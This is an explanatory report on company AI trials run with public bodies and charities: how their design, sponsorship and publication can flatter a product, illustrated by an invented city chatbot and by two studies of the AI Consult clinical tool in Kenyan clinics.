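# Public-interest bodies in company AI trials: what the trials show and how they affect deployment

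## What happens when a public body or charity joins a company's AI trial?

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products often try them out with public-interest bodies, which are organisations that exist to serve the public, such as government departments, regulators, charities, foundations, trade unions and intergovernmental agencies. A pilot is a limited first use of a product in real conditions, whether or not anyone measures its effects properly. A trial is a pilot or study that researchers design to measure a product's effect against a comparison group of people or sites without the product, which shows what would have happened anyway. A joint trial is one in which a company and a public-interest body both take part. Recent cases include an AI tool in Kenyan clinics and Microsoft's Copilot assistant in UK government offices.

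A buyer or regulator can learn from a joint trial whether a product works. The company can use a respected partner's name as soon as the trial is announced, before there are any results.

### Four arrangements

In a workplace or field trial, staff or members of the public use the product in their ordinary work or life. The US health department planned such a pilot in 2026, hoping to learn how employees use more sophisticated AI tools and what it would take to deploy them across the agency (Kelley, 2026, *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots*).

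In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected firms test a product under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The Datasphere Initiative had identified more than 60 sandboxes for AI, data and technology by February 2025, according to the OECD article *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*. What a firm may do in a sandbox depends on national law.

Under a safety-testing agreement, a developer lets an outside body test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The tests don't measure how useful the model is, and they usually don't involve ordinary users. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced US models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

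In the remaining arrangement, a public-interest body mainly lends its name to a company's programme. It appears as a partner in a training scheme, fund or announcement, and measures little or nothing. One way to recognise such a programme is that little or no work would stop if the body withdrew. A project can combine several types of arrangement. For example, a firm may run a field trial inside a sandbox and advertise both.

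### What each side brings and wants

The company brings the product, engineers who understand it and often money. It may also give in-kind support (free licences, computing credits or staff time in place of cash). Recent supply deals, which are purchases rather than trials, show how much a supplier can offer. In September 2026 OpenAI offered to waive its licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and halve usage charges for US federal, state, local and tribal governments (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*). In October 2026 Anthropic announced a 40% government discount and a programme to help agencies use its Claude models (*Expanding our partnership with GSA*).

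The public-interest body brings real users, records about them, permission to operate in a clinic or a benefits office, and a reputation for having no stake in the sale, all of which are hard for a company to buy.

Companies want evidence, feedback and customers. Anthropic reported that about 500 US government organisations were using Claude and that weekly users of its government product had grown about eightfold since February. Public bodies want better or cheaper services, and politicians may simply want to appear modern. Regulators have a further motive. Many lack the technical skill to supervise AI systems, according to the OECD article, and working with a firm is one way to gain it.

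These aims are compatible as long as a trial's results are good. In December 2026, OpenAI suggested in *Expanding AI access for California's public servants* that its new agreement with the state could speed up the processing of government applications. A trial could test this. If applications moved no faster, OpenAI would lose a selling point, even though the finding would be financially useful to the state.

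### Six decisions, and who makes them

Control of a joint trial depends on six decisions, which an invented case will illustrate. Suppose a city's housing office cannot keep up with its phone calls. A supplier offers six months' free use of a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about rent support, and a tenants' charity agrees to help check the answers.

**The question and the primary outcome.** The primary outcome is the one result that everyone agrees in advance to judge the trial by. The supplier proposes using the share of conversations that end without a transfer to staff. Of the first 1,000 conversations, 700 end that way, so the chatbot scores 70%. The charity then rings the tenants and finds that 250 of those 700 had given up. The other 450 had received a correct answer that they could act on, so the chatbot scores 45% by that measure. The number of transfers avoided is a process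 outcome, which measures how the work was done. The city presumably cares more about whether tenants get their rent support.

**The sites and the comparison group.** Even the 45% means little without a figure for the telephone line. The chatbot is an improvement if the line gives 40% of callers a usable answer, but it leaves tenants worse off if the line manages 60%. The supplier would like to start in the two neighbourhood offices whose managers volunteered. The city could instead draw lots among all its offices and compare those that get the chatbot with those that wait. *Trying It Out* (Jowell, 2003), a review of government pilots for the UK Cabinet Office, recommended this kind of random selection for changes to services such as schools, hospitals and job centres.

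The sponsor, the organisation legally responsible for a study, may not be the one that pays for it. Here the city is the sponsor, while the supplier provides the licences and two engineers. Nobody has yet paid for the evaluation. One UK department told Jowell's review that it had spent 0.5% to 2% of programme budgets on pilots and policy trials. A city that sets its evaluation budget as a share of the product's price will have no budget when the product is free, so the supplier's offer to do the analysis will look attractive.

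**Data access and analysis.** The supplier keeps the conversations on its servers, and the city receives a monthly summary. No one can tell from the summary whether a tenant was satisfied or gave up. To find out, the city needs the full logs, a lawful way to match them with its rent-support records, and an analyst who does not work for the supplier.

The draft contract gives the supplier approval over any public statement about the chatbot. The city could remove that clause and preregister the trial, which means publishing the questions and the analysis plan before the results are known. Jowell proposed a modest safeguard that would also work here, which is to announce in advance when and how the findings will appear, so that people notice if they don't.

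The free period ends in month six, but the evaluation isn't due until month nine. By then the housing office may have let telephone staff go. That would be the start of lock-in, where leaving a supplier has become so costly that the buyer stays regardless of the evidence. The city would be safer if it wrote down at the start which result would lead it to stop, and kept the telephone line running until it had the evaluation results.

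A public body or charity is independent to the extent that it can choose the question, see the data, publish the answer and act on it without the consent of a party that gains from one answer. A city can control most of these decisions and still be unable to use that control because of one bad clause in its agreement with the company. A mayor who has launched the chatbot on television has a stake in its success, just as the company does. Jowell wanted pilots to be free of "real or perceived pressure to deliver 'good news'", and advised the ministers and officials closest to a policy to consider keeping their distance from decisions about a pilot's methods and the release of its findings.

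The same concern has arisen in AI safety testing. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department, is the US government's testing centre. In November 2026 PBS News reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*AP sources*, 2026). CAISSI also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Greater independence from the companies would not solve either problem.

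### Why governments run pilots

A city could settle all six decisions sensibly and still mislead people about the reason for its pilot. The best guide to this problem comes from work on public policy. Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015), in *The Multiple Purposes of Policy Piloting and Their Consequences*, examined three English health and social care programmes of the mid-2000s, using 31 interviews and more than 50 policy documents. They distinguished four purposes:

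- to experiment, which means finding out whether a policy works, and requires genuine uncertainty about the answer;
- to start early, as the first step of a national roll-out;
- to demonstrate, by picking the most capable places to show others how it is done;
- to learn how to run something whose practical details nobody has worked out.

All four are respectable, but they call for different designs. The invented city should choose its best-run housing office for a demonstration, but an experiment needs ordinary offices, including some that don't use the chatbot. It becomes a problem if the city presents a demonstration as an experiment and uses the result from its best office to claim what the chatbot will do everywhere.

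A trial's purpose can also change while it is running. In the Individual Budgets pilots, thirteen English councils gave randomly chosen social care users a budget to buy their own services. Less than a year in, a new minister announced that individual budgets would become national policy, which was the decision the trial was supposed to inform. The trial continued, but according to Ettelt and colleagues, councils then had to prepare for the roll-out while explaining to people in the comparison group why they still could not have a budget.

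Another of the programmes, which funded preventive services for older people, changed in the opposite direction. It began as a chance to learn from more than 600 varied local projects, but officials later demanded that its overall impact be measured. By then the evaluators could no longer select control groups, so they had to construct a comparison from a national household survey.

None of these programmes tested a company's AI product, and all three date from a period of generous public spending. But Ettelt and colleagues chose them as examples of unusually thorough evaluation that the health department itself had confidence in, so hastier pilots are unlikely to keep their purposes clearer.

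Jowell had seen the confusion twelve years earlier and blamed it partly on vocabulary. The review recommended reserving the word "pilot" for rigorous early evaluation of a policy that is still open to change. It advised against names like "trailblazer" and "pathfinder", which imply success before anyone has measured it. One minister recalled being offered a choice of such labels. Jowell thought a pilot redundant if a policy and its method of delivery were both fixed, but the review still favoured one if only the broad commitment was fixed, because it could expose unintended harm while there was time to adjust.

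Under this scheme, the US health department's pilot is mainly for learning. The department may well find out what training and access its staff need, but it would need a different design to show that its work improved.

### Legitimacy and capture

Two terms recur in arguments about joint trials, and people use both loosely.

Legitimacy is a general belief that an organisation or product is proper and acceptable. The standard definition, from the sociologist Mark Suchman (1995), is "a generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by a society's norms and beliefs. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review co-written by Suchman, shortens this to perceived appropriateness. Because both definitions concern what people believe, a chatbot can become legitimate because it gives tenants good answers, or because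 a city uses it and other cities assume that somebody checked it.

Researchers know that second route well. Deephouse and colleagues distinguish organisations that people judge proper after deliberate scrutiny from those they accept without thinking, and observe that acceptance often follows because an influential body, such as a state agency, has recently given its approval. They say legitimacy can pass from one organisation to another through endorsements and formal relationships. Legitimacy has commercial value because most people will deal only with organisations they regard as legitimate, and they ask those organisations fewer questions. The review cites the old saying that nobody ever lost their job by buying IBM. Much of the evidence concerns hospitals, banks and non-profit groups, so applying it to AI suppliers is an inference, though a modest one.

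Regulatory capture is the drift of a public body towards serving the industry it is meant to oversee. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard for showing it. Regulation must move, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry must have intended this and acted to bring it about. Benefit to the industry is not enough to show capture, since good regulation can also suit the firms it covers. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves some. By this standard, one chatbot trial with results that favour the company is not capture, and a housing office that buys software is not the supplier's regulator in any case. A regulator that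 repeatedly let firms choose what it tested, and harmed the public by doing so, would come much closer to meeting the standard.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, define corporate capture more broadly, as a process by which regulation and public bodies come to act for corporations rather than people. They identified 27 patterns of capture and found 249 matching cases in 100 news articles published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. One of the most common patterns was the narrative that regulation stifles innovation. Because the articles cluster around moments of intense lobbying, the count is useful as a catalogue of methods but provides little evidence of how often public bodies give in to companies. The count alone also would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test of intent and effect.

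### Learning, or marketing with public help?

Defenders of joint trials argue that there is no other way to find out how a product behaves in real use. Developers cannot foresee every question a worried tenant will ask, and a public body cannot study a product it has no access to. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which brought together 17 organisations deploying AI and 16 specialist testers, supports their argument. According to the OECD article, one chatbot handled English queries safely but leaked confidential information when a user wrote in Mandarin. It is far better to find such a fault in a test than to have the public discover it. Jowell made the same case for policy pilots, comparing them to insurance and counting a pilot that exposes a flaw as a success.

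Critics see these trials as marketing done with public help. Even if the product disappoints, the supplier gets trained users, public-sector data and a famous partner. Privacy International, in *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, asks who controls the AI systems that governments are adopting and whether public services are turning into private black boxes. Secrecy adds to the suspicion. In September 2026 CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, reported that the government had still not released the voluntary testing framework it had finalised the month before, so outsiders could not judge how demanding it was.

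Both sides overstate their case a little. "No other way" is too strong, because a city could buy the chatbot at full price, hire its own evaluators and treat the supplier only as a vendor. That would cost more, and the city might still need the supplier's help to obtain usable logs. The critics have to account for cases like the Mandarin leak, where companies took part and unwelcome findings still came out. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, argues that industry participation is an important part of making AI regulation but can also lead to capture, and this middle position applies fairly well to trials too.

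A single trial can both test a technology and help promote it. The third programme that Ettelt and colleagues studied, the Whole System Demonstrators, was a randomised trial, with more than 6,000 participants, of equipment for monitoring patients at home. While it ran, the health department also commissioned a network to encourage local health organisations to consider investing in the same technology. Interviewees said that a key reason for such a large trial was to convince professionals who were resisting the equipment. So officials were promoting the technology while its evaluators were supposed to be uncertain whether it worked. But the wish to persuade also led to a rigorous design, because doctors would have dismissed a weaker one.

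The invented city could be in the same position. It might choose offices at random, keep the full logs and hire a careful analyst, but the supplier could still put the city's crest in its brochure in the first week. If the chatbot then gives 45% of tenants a usable answer, compared with 60% for the telephone line, other cities will see only the brochure unless the contract lets this city publish its results.

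## How can the design of a trial favour the product being tested?

A city can publish everything about its chatbot trial and still report a flattering result. Decisions about what to count, which offices go first, how much help staff get and when to stop can each raise or lower the result. They can favour the product even when everyone involved is honest. For example, a supplier may think it sensible to start with the keenest offices, and the city may agree because those offices complain less.

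### What studies of AI products show

A supplier that tests an AI programming assistant in a laboratory has picked the setting where it is likely to look best, perhaps without meaning to. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of programmers' output, published between 2022 and 2025. The average gain was 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. A standard deviation is a unit based on how much results usually vary between people or projects. The laboratory gain means roughly that a typical programmer with AI did better than three quarters of those without it. The other two averages did not differ reliably from zero. Laboratory tasks tend to be short and self-contained, while real programming involves old code, colleagues and checking.

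The studies with a higher risk of bias also averaged a larger gain than the sounder ones (0.50 against 0.08), although with so few studies the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.089). The tools have improved a great deal since 2025, so these averages are out of date, but laboratory tasks still differ from office work.

Maier and colleagues did not sort the studies by funder. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, does flag vendor funding, including GitHub's funding of controlled experiments on its own programming assistant. The review rates those experiments as rigorous but advises readers to consider the funding when weighing them.

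Manufacturers are involved in many studies of AI products for medical imaging. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) looked for published evidence on 173 products certified for sale in Europe. Only 45% of the 421 papers they added to an earlier review were independent of the vendor. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that 38% of 131 studies of AI devices that read eye images were independent.

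These counts don't show that manufacturers' studies reach different answers. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* includes a small direct comparison, which shows no clear advantage for the sponsor. The software caught 94% of fractures in four industry-funded studies, against 89% in eleven studies without industry money, but it correctly cleared only 86% of the cases without a fracture, against 90% in the other studies. A product set to flag more images will catch more fractures and raise more false alarms, so the two groups of studies may just have used different settings.

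*Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* reviews four suppliers' stroke software. Although 86% of the literature was independent, the most favourable claims about one emerging use often came from manufacturers' own briefs and pilots. A public body is most likely to join a trial when a use is new and little other evidence exists.

### What the trial counts, and against what

A trial can favour a product by measuring an easy outcome, one the product can improve without helping anybody much. Of the 421 radiology papers, 57% measured how accurately the software read a scan. About 24% examined whether it changed a doctor's diagnosis, the patient's treatment or health, or costs. Accuracy is reasonable to measure, and researchers can measure it quickly with old scans. But an accurate product may change nothing for patients if radiologists were already catching the same cases.

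A review of 373 education studies, summarised by EdCentral, sorted 1,553 results by who had created the test and found larger average effects on tests made by people with a possible stake in the programme. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because a developer's test naturally covers what the developer's lessons teach. Similarly, a chatbot supplier's dashboard counts closed conversations because the supplier built the product to close them.

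Without a comparison group, a product can get credit for an improvement that would have happened anyway. Suppose the housing office brings in its chatbot just after a rent increase, when callers wait 40 minutes, and three months later they wait 25. The wait would probably have fallen without the chatbot, since most tenants with questions about the increase have asked them by then. Offices tend to seek help when things are at their worst, so this error usually favours the product.

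A weak comparison can also favour the product being tested. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports that developers published with open-weight language models, which anyone can download. In 22, the developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports, where the test conditions may have differed. In eight, they reran the rival models under one common setup. Outsiders can seldom check a score against another party's result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers almost 50,000 combinations of a model and a benchmark (a standard test for AI models), and 98.2% of them had results from only one party.

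Self-reported benefits are hard to interpret. A worker who says that an assistant saved 30 minutes has to estimate how long the task would have taken without it, and may forget the time spent correcting a draft. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, noted that some software developers report very high speed-ups, but that its earlier research had found such estimates quite unreliable. Timing the work has also become difficult, because some developers now work on another task while they wait for an AI agent to finish the first.

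### Volunteers

Suppose a department gives an AI writing assistant to 1,000 staff, of whom 700 volunteered and 300 were chosen at random. The volunteers save 30 minutes a day each and the randomly chosen staff save 10. The department's report gives the average:

(700 × 30 + 300 × 10) ÷ 1,000 = 24 minutes

The figure of 24 minutes saved per person per day is correct for the pilot. A second department reads the report and buys the assistant for its 10,000 staff, who resemble the random group. They save 10 minutes each, so the department saves about 1,670 hours a day instead of the 4,000 it expected.

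If a share *v* of a department's staff resemble the volunteers and the rest resemble the random group, the average saving is 10 + 20*v* minutes. The pilot's figure applies only where *v* is 0.7. Adding a comparison group drawn from the volunteers would not solve this, because the resulting estimate of 30 minutes would be accurate only for people who volunteer. The department could avoid misleading anyone, at no cost, by reporting the two groups separately.

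Volunteers may have more of the kind of work that the product does well, or more patience with its faults, than people who don't volunteer. Andersen and Hvidman (2020), writing about education programmes for parents, point out that the people who would gain most may also be the most likely to join a study. UK departments have tested office assistants partly on volunteers, so this could affect their results.

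Volunteering can also make a product look worse. In METR's first experiment, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks with AI. METR began a second in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and randomly decided whether a developer could use AI on each task. By then many developers did not want to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

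The developers who returned from the first experiment took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less. METR believes the true gain is probably larger, but called its data very weak evidence of how large. Whether a trial overstates or understates a product's benefit seems to depend on what participants have to agree to. Enthusiasts are drawn to a trial that offers free access to a product but avoid one in which they might have to give it up.

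### The best-prepared sites

Organisations also volunteer for trials, and the best measurement of how this affects results comes from trials of home energy reports. The American company Opower mailed households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, examined 111 randomised trials of these reports, covering 8.6 million households and 58 electricity companies. Households at the first ten sites cut their use by about 1.7%, compared with an average of 1.31% across all 111 sites.

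Allcott then tested whether a careful analyst could have predicted this. Allcott used data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict savings at the next 101, adjusting for measurable differences such as home size and heating type. The predictions were still 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high. In a national programme, an error of that size would amount to between $560 million and $920 million of electricity a year at retail prices.

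The decline had several causes. Electricity companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas adopted the programme sooner, and their customers responded to it more. Many companies began with heavy users, who had more to cut, and later extended the programme to everyone else. Profit-making companies tended to wait for proof, and their customers responded less once the companies joined. Starting with the most responsive customers makes good use of a limited budget, so Allcott does not call any of this irrational. It causes errors only when somebody uses the early figure to forecast the later one.

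All 111 trials were randomised, so randomising properly within a site does not protect against a poor choice of sites. The reasons for the decline should also apply to AI, because AI suppliers also look for keen customers first, and those customers pick the teams with the most suitable work. The size of the decline may differ, because Opower's reports stayed much the same from site to site, while AI products change quickly. A late adopter may therefore have a less suitable office but get a better product.

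Allcott also gives a medical example in which the choice of sites may have led to deaths. Two large trials in the 1990s tested an operation on the carotid artery in the neck, and accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The operation did well and its use nearly doubled. Other researchers then found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where drug treatment might have been better for some patients. An AI tool that depends on skilled nurses to spot its mistakes could likewise do worse in clinics with fewer of them.

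### Support that ends with the trial

When a city pilots a chatbot in its housing office, the supplier's engineers may sit in the office and correct wrong answers within the hour. The trial then measures the chatbot with the engineers' help, but the city will later buy only the chatbot.

*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that comes close to isolating this effect. Researchers randomly divided 192 government primary schools into three groups of 64. The first group got no extra teacher, the second got one on a fixed-term contract managed by the charity World Vision Kenya, and the third got one on the same terms managed by the Ministry of Education. Test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's group, roughly enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 57th percentile, while the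 effect in the ministry's group was close to zero.

Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. Bold and colleagues offer other, tentative explanations. The ministry made fewer monitoring visits and paid salaries later. The national teachers' union was also fighting the government's plan to hire contract teachers across the country, which may have made the ministry's teachers doubt that good work would affect whether they kept their jobs. The result for the ministry's group also depends somewhat on how one adjusts for its pupils' higher starting scores.

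The government hired 18,000 contract teachers in October 2010, four months after the pilot's teachers had started and a year before the follow-up tests. It did not use the versions of the contract that produced the largest gains.

This evidence is about who ran a programme, and no school had support withdrawn halfway through. Career concerns also cannot affect how software performs. But a chatbot needs someone to update its rent rules, watch for errors and deal with complaints, and a public office may do these jobs more slowly than a supplier trying to win a contract. It would be reasonable to expect some loss when the engineers leave, though the city cannot work out how much from the Kenyan figures.

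### Stopping, publishing and summing up

A trial can also favour a product if the people running it check the results as they arrive and stop when they look good. If a product has no effect, the conventional test for statistical significance still has a 5% chance of showing one when analysts run it once, at the end. If they run the test at five equally spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. Medical researchers who plan to check early set a stricter threshold to allow for this. An office pilot that continues "until the system settles down" has no such allowance, and the reported figure will usually come from a week when the product did well.

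A supplier can also favour its product by choosing which trials to publish. If it runs ten small pilots and writes up only the best three, the product will look better than it would if all ten were published, even if each write-up is accurate. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations*, studied education programmes in the What Works Clearinghouse, the US education department's archive of evaluations. An earlier version of their study covered roughly 170 reading and maths evaluations, according to The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*. Evaluations that developers had carried out or commissioned showed benefits to pupils about 70% larger than independent ones did. Wolf told The Hechinger Report that companies are unlikely to publish bad results, and speculated that they are more likely to "brand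 a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away". If so, that supports Jowell's wish to keep the word "pilot" for rigorous work.

AI developers, too, are tempted to design tests in their own favour each time they release a model. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". According to LeCun, the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. That is more than an innocent design choice, but it grows out of the habit of trying several versions and reporting the best, which can seem innocent.

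A trial's summary can also favour the product, and many readers see nothing else. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, looked at 66 allergy and immunology trials that had failed to show a significant effect on their main outcome. In 35 of them, the abstract still suggested success. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* reports a higher rate, but it counts any abstract with at least one of seven faults, the most common of which was leaving out side effects.

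Neither of these studies shows that company money makes summaries more generous, but a larger review suggests that it does. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Conclusions matched results 0.83 times as often in the industry-sponsored studies as in the others.

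### Do sponsors simply back better products?

The same Cochrane review, the standard source on sponsorship as a whole, found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. So if 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions. They could not explain the gap with the usual checklist of faults in a trial's methods. The industry-sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment.

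Companies can reasonably reply to figures like these that sponsored products might do better because they are better. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, and no sensible firm spends that on a product it expects to fail. The Cochrane comparison cannot rule this explanation out, because its two groups of studies often tested different products. Wolf's comparison of education programmes has the same limitation.

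Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared psychiatric drug trials that tested the same pairs of drugs but had different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials of it against Prozac, a rival's drug. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the antidepressant and antipsychotic trials in the data, a drug appeared 49% more effective against the same competitors when its manufacturer was involved than when the manufacturer was not.

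The companies' reply is partly right. Oostrom found that firms do test more effective drugs, and that they also choose to compare them with weaker ones. But neither fact can explain a gap that remains when trials compare the same drugs. Differences in dose, trial length and type of patient did not explain it either. Most of the gap arose because trials that favoured the manufacturer's drug were more likely to be published. It was smaller after medical journals began requiring preregistration in 2005.

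Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, questions whether funding is a bias in its own right, arguing that researchers have identified no clear mechanism and lack compelling evidence of a systematic error in industry's favour. Oostrom's work does offer a mechanism, although it could be classed as publication bias rather than funding bias. Either way, a sponsored trial may be sound, but a buyer cannot learn from it how many other trials the company never published.

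The evidence can also be biased even when the researchers are honest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes "industrial selection", in which firms fund scientists whose views already suit them and then don't interfere with their work. The invented supplier would be doing this if it funded only analysts who prefer to count transfers avoided.

Nobody has yet published a comparison for AI products as clean as Oostrom's on a similar scale. Allcott's and Bold's studies do help answer the companies' reply, since each followed a single programme and still found that results depended on where it ran or who managed it. Sponsorship is harder to study because it can go undisclosed. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the papers it examined had ties to industry, while only one in five papers disclosed any. If AI research is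 similar, some of the studies that reviewers count as independent are not, and comparisons like the one for fracture software will understate any difference. Gifts in kind can also obscure sponsorship. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for people who write trial protocols, treats free products and services as financial support, so a city that accepts free chatbot licences has accepted funding.

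Joint trials are fairly similar to medical trials funded by both companies and other sources. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. A second funder may have made the researchers more cautious or preferred questions with less certain answers. Both percentages are probably higher than in trials generally, since these are the most cited trials and doctors tend to cite successes.

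## What did a company study and an independent trial find about the same clinic tool?

AI Consult is a program that checks clinicians' notes for mistakes during a patient's visit. Researchers tested it twice in 2025, in almost the same set of Kenyan clinics. OpenAI, whose model the program uses, paid for the first study and helped to analyse it. PATH, a non-profit global health organisation, sponsored the second study, a trial, with money from the Gates Foundation. OpenAI had no part in analysing the trial. The product barely changed between the two studies, so a better product cannot explain any difference in their results.

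### How AI Consult works

Penda Health is a social enterprise that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and has more than 1,000 patient visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and treats everything from coughs to chest pain, often with no senior colleague to ask.

AI Consult runs inside the software that officers use for patient records. When an officer finishes one part of the record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or prescription, and moves to another, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. The software leaves out the patient's name and other identifying details, and adds instructions about Kenyan guidelines and local diseases. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, but the officer makes every decision. Green means no concern. Yellow means a moderate concern, and the officer can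 open the advice or ignore it. Red means a possible danger to the patient, and the officer must acknowledge a pop-up before continuing.

In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert advised checking his heart because his heart rate was high. Njeri heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said that without the alert, the boy "would have just gone home."

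An earlier version gave advice only when an officer pressed a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. The 2025 version checks every visit.

### The company study

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues reported the first study in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (July 2025). Ten of the 18 authors worked at Penda and seven at OpenAI. From 30 January to 18 April, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups in its table add up to 39,579.

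The main results come from a much smaller sample of 5,666 visits. OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, who read the records of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. That group also had 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in ordering tests. The paper's figures imply that about 29% of visits in the AI Consult group had diagnostic errors, compared with about 35% in the other group, and that about 49% had treatment errors, compared with about 57%.

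Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. In the AI Consult group 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Only about 38% of patients answered, so Korom and colleagues treated this result as exploratory.

The study was well designed in several ways. Penda assigned the tool at random, the physicians rated records blind, and the paper reported the disappointing patient result. But there are two reasons to be cautious about the 16% and 13% figures.

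The physicians could judge only what clinicians had written down. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who gave the same care but described it more fully could therefore have received a better score. Also, when two physicians rated the same record, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance would predict.

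The other is that Penda worked hard to get clinicians to use the tool. In the first month clinicians received training but no further encouragement, and they often ignored red alerts. Diagnostic errors were 6% lower and treatment errors 4% lower in the tool group that month, but neither difference was statistically significant. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they ranked on the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. That share fell from 35–40% to 20%. The headline figures come from the seven weeks after the coaching began, so they measure the combined effect of AI Consult and the coaching. Korom and colleagues acknowledge this and call such support essential. A clinic that buys only the software would probably get results closer to the first month's.

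### The PATH trial

The trial began enrolling patients on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. In Global Washington's *AI with Accountability*, Bilal Mateen, PATH's chief AI officer, described its purpose with the question "is there a benefit to the patient?"

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, presented the results in *Nature Medicine* in the summer of 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death.

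Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Six Kenyan family physicians, who also did not know, then decided which cases were failures. The trial lost touch with only 90 patients, so its patient results are far more complete than the company study's. However, 61 of those patients were from the tool group and 29 from the other, and these losses are not negligible beside a total of 196 failures.

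Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). Because failures were rare, this means roughly 23% fewer of them. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no effect or slight harm. Per 1,000 patients, the estimate is five fewer failures, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

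In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that a record got a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the researchers found no clear difference in particular decisions, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics or whether adults with high blood pressure started treatment. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may have been in the wording rather than the care.

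The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision whether to follow it was justified in just 28% of cases. Unlike the company study, the trial added no incentives for using the tool. Agweyu and colleagues argue that this fairly reflects ordinary use, but note that it may have weakened the effect.

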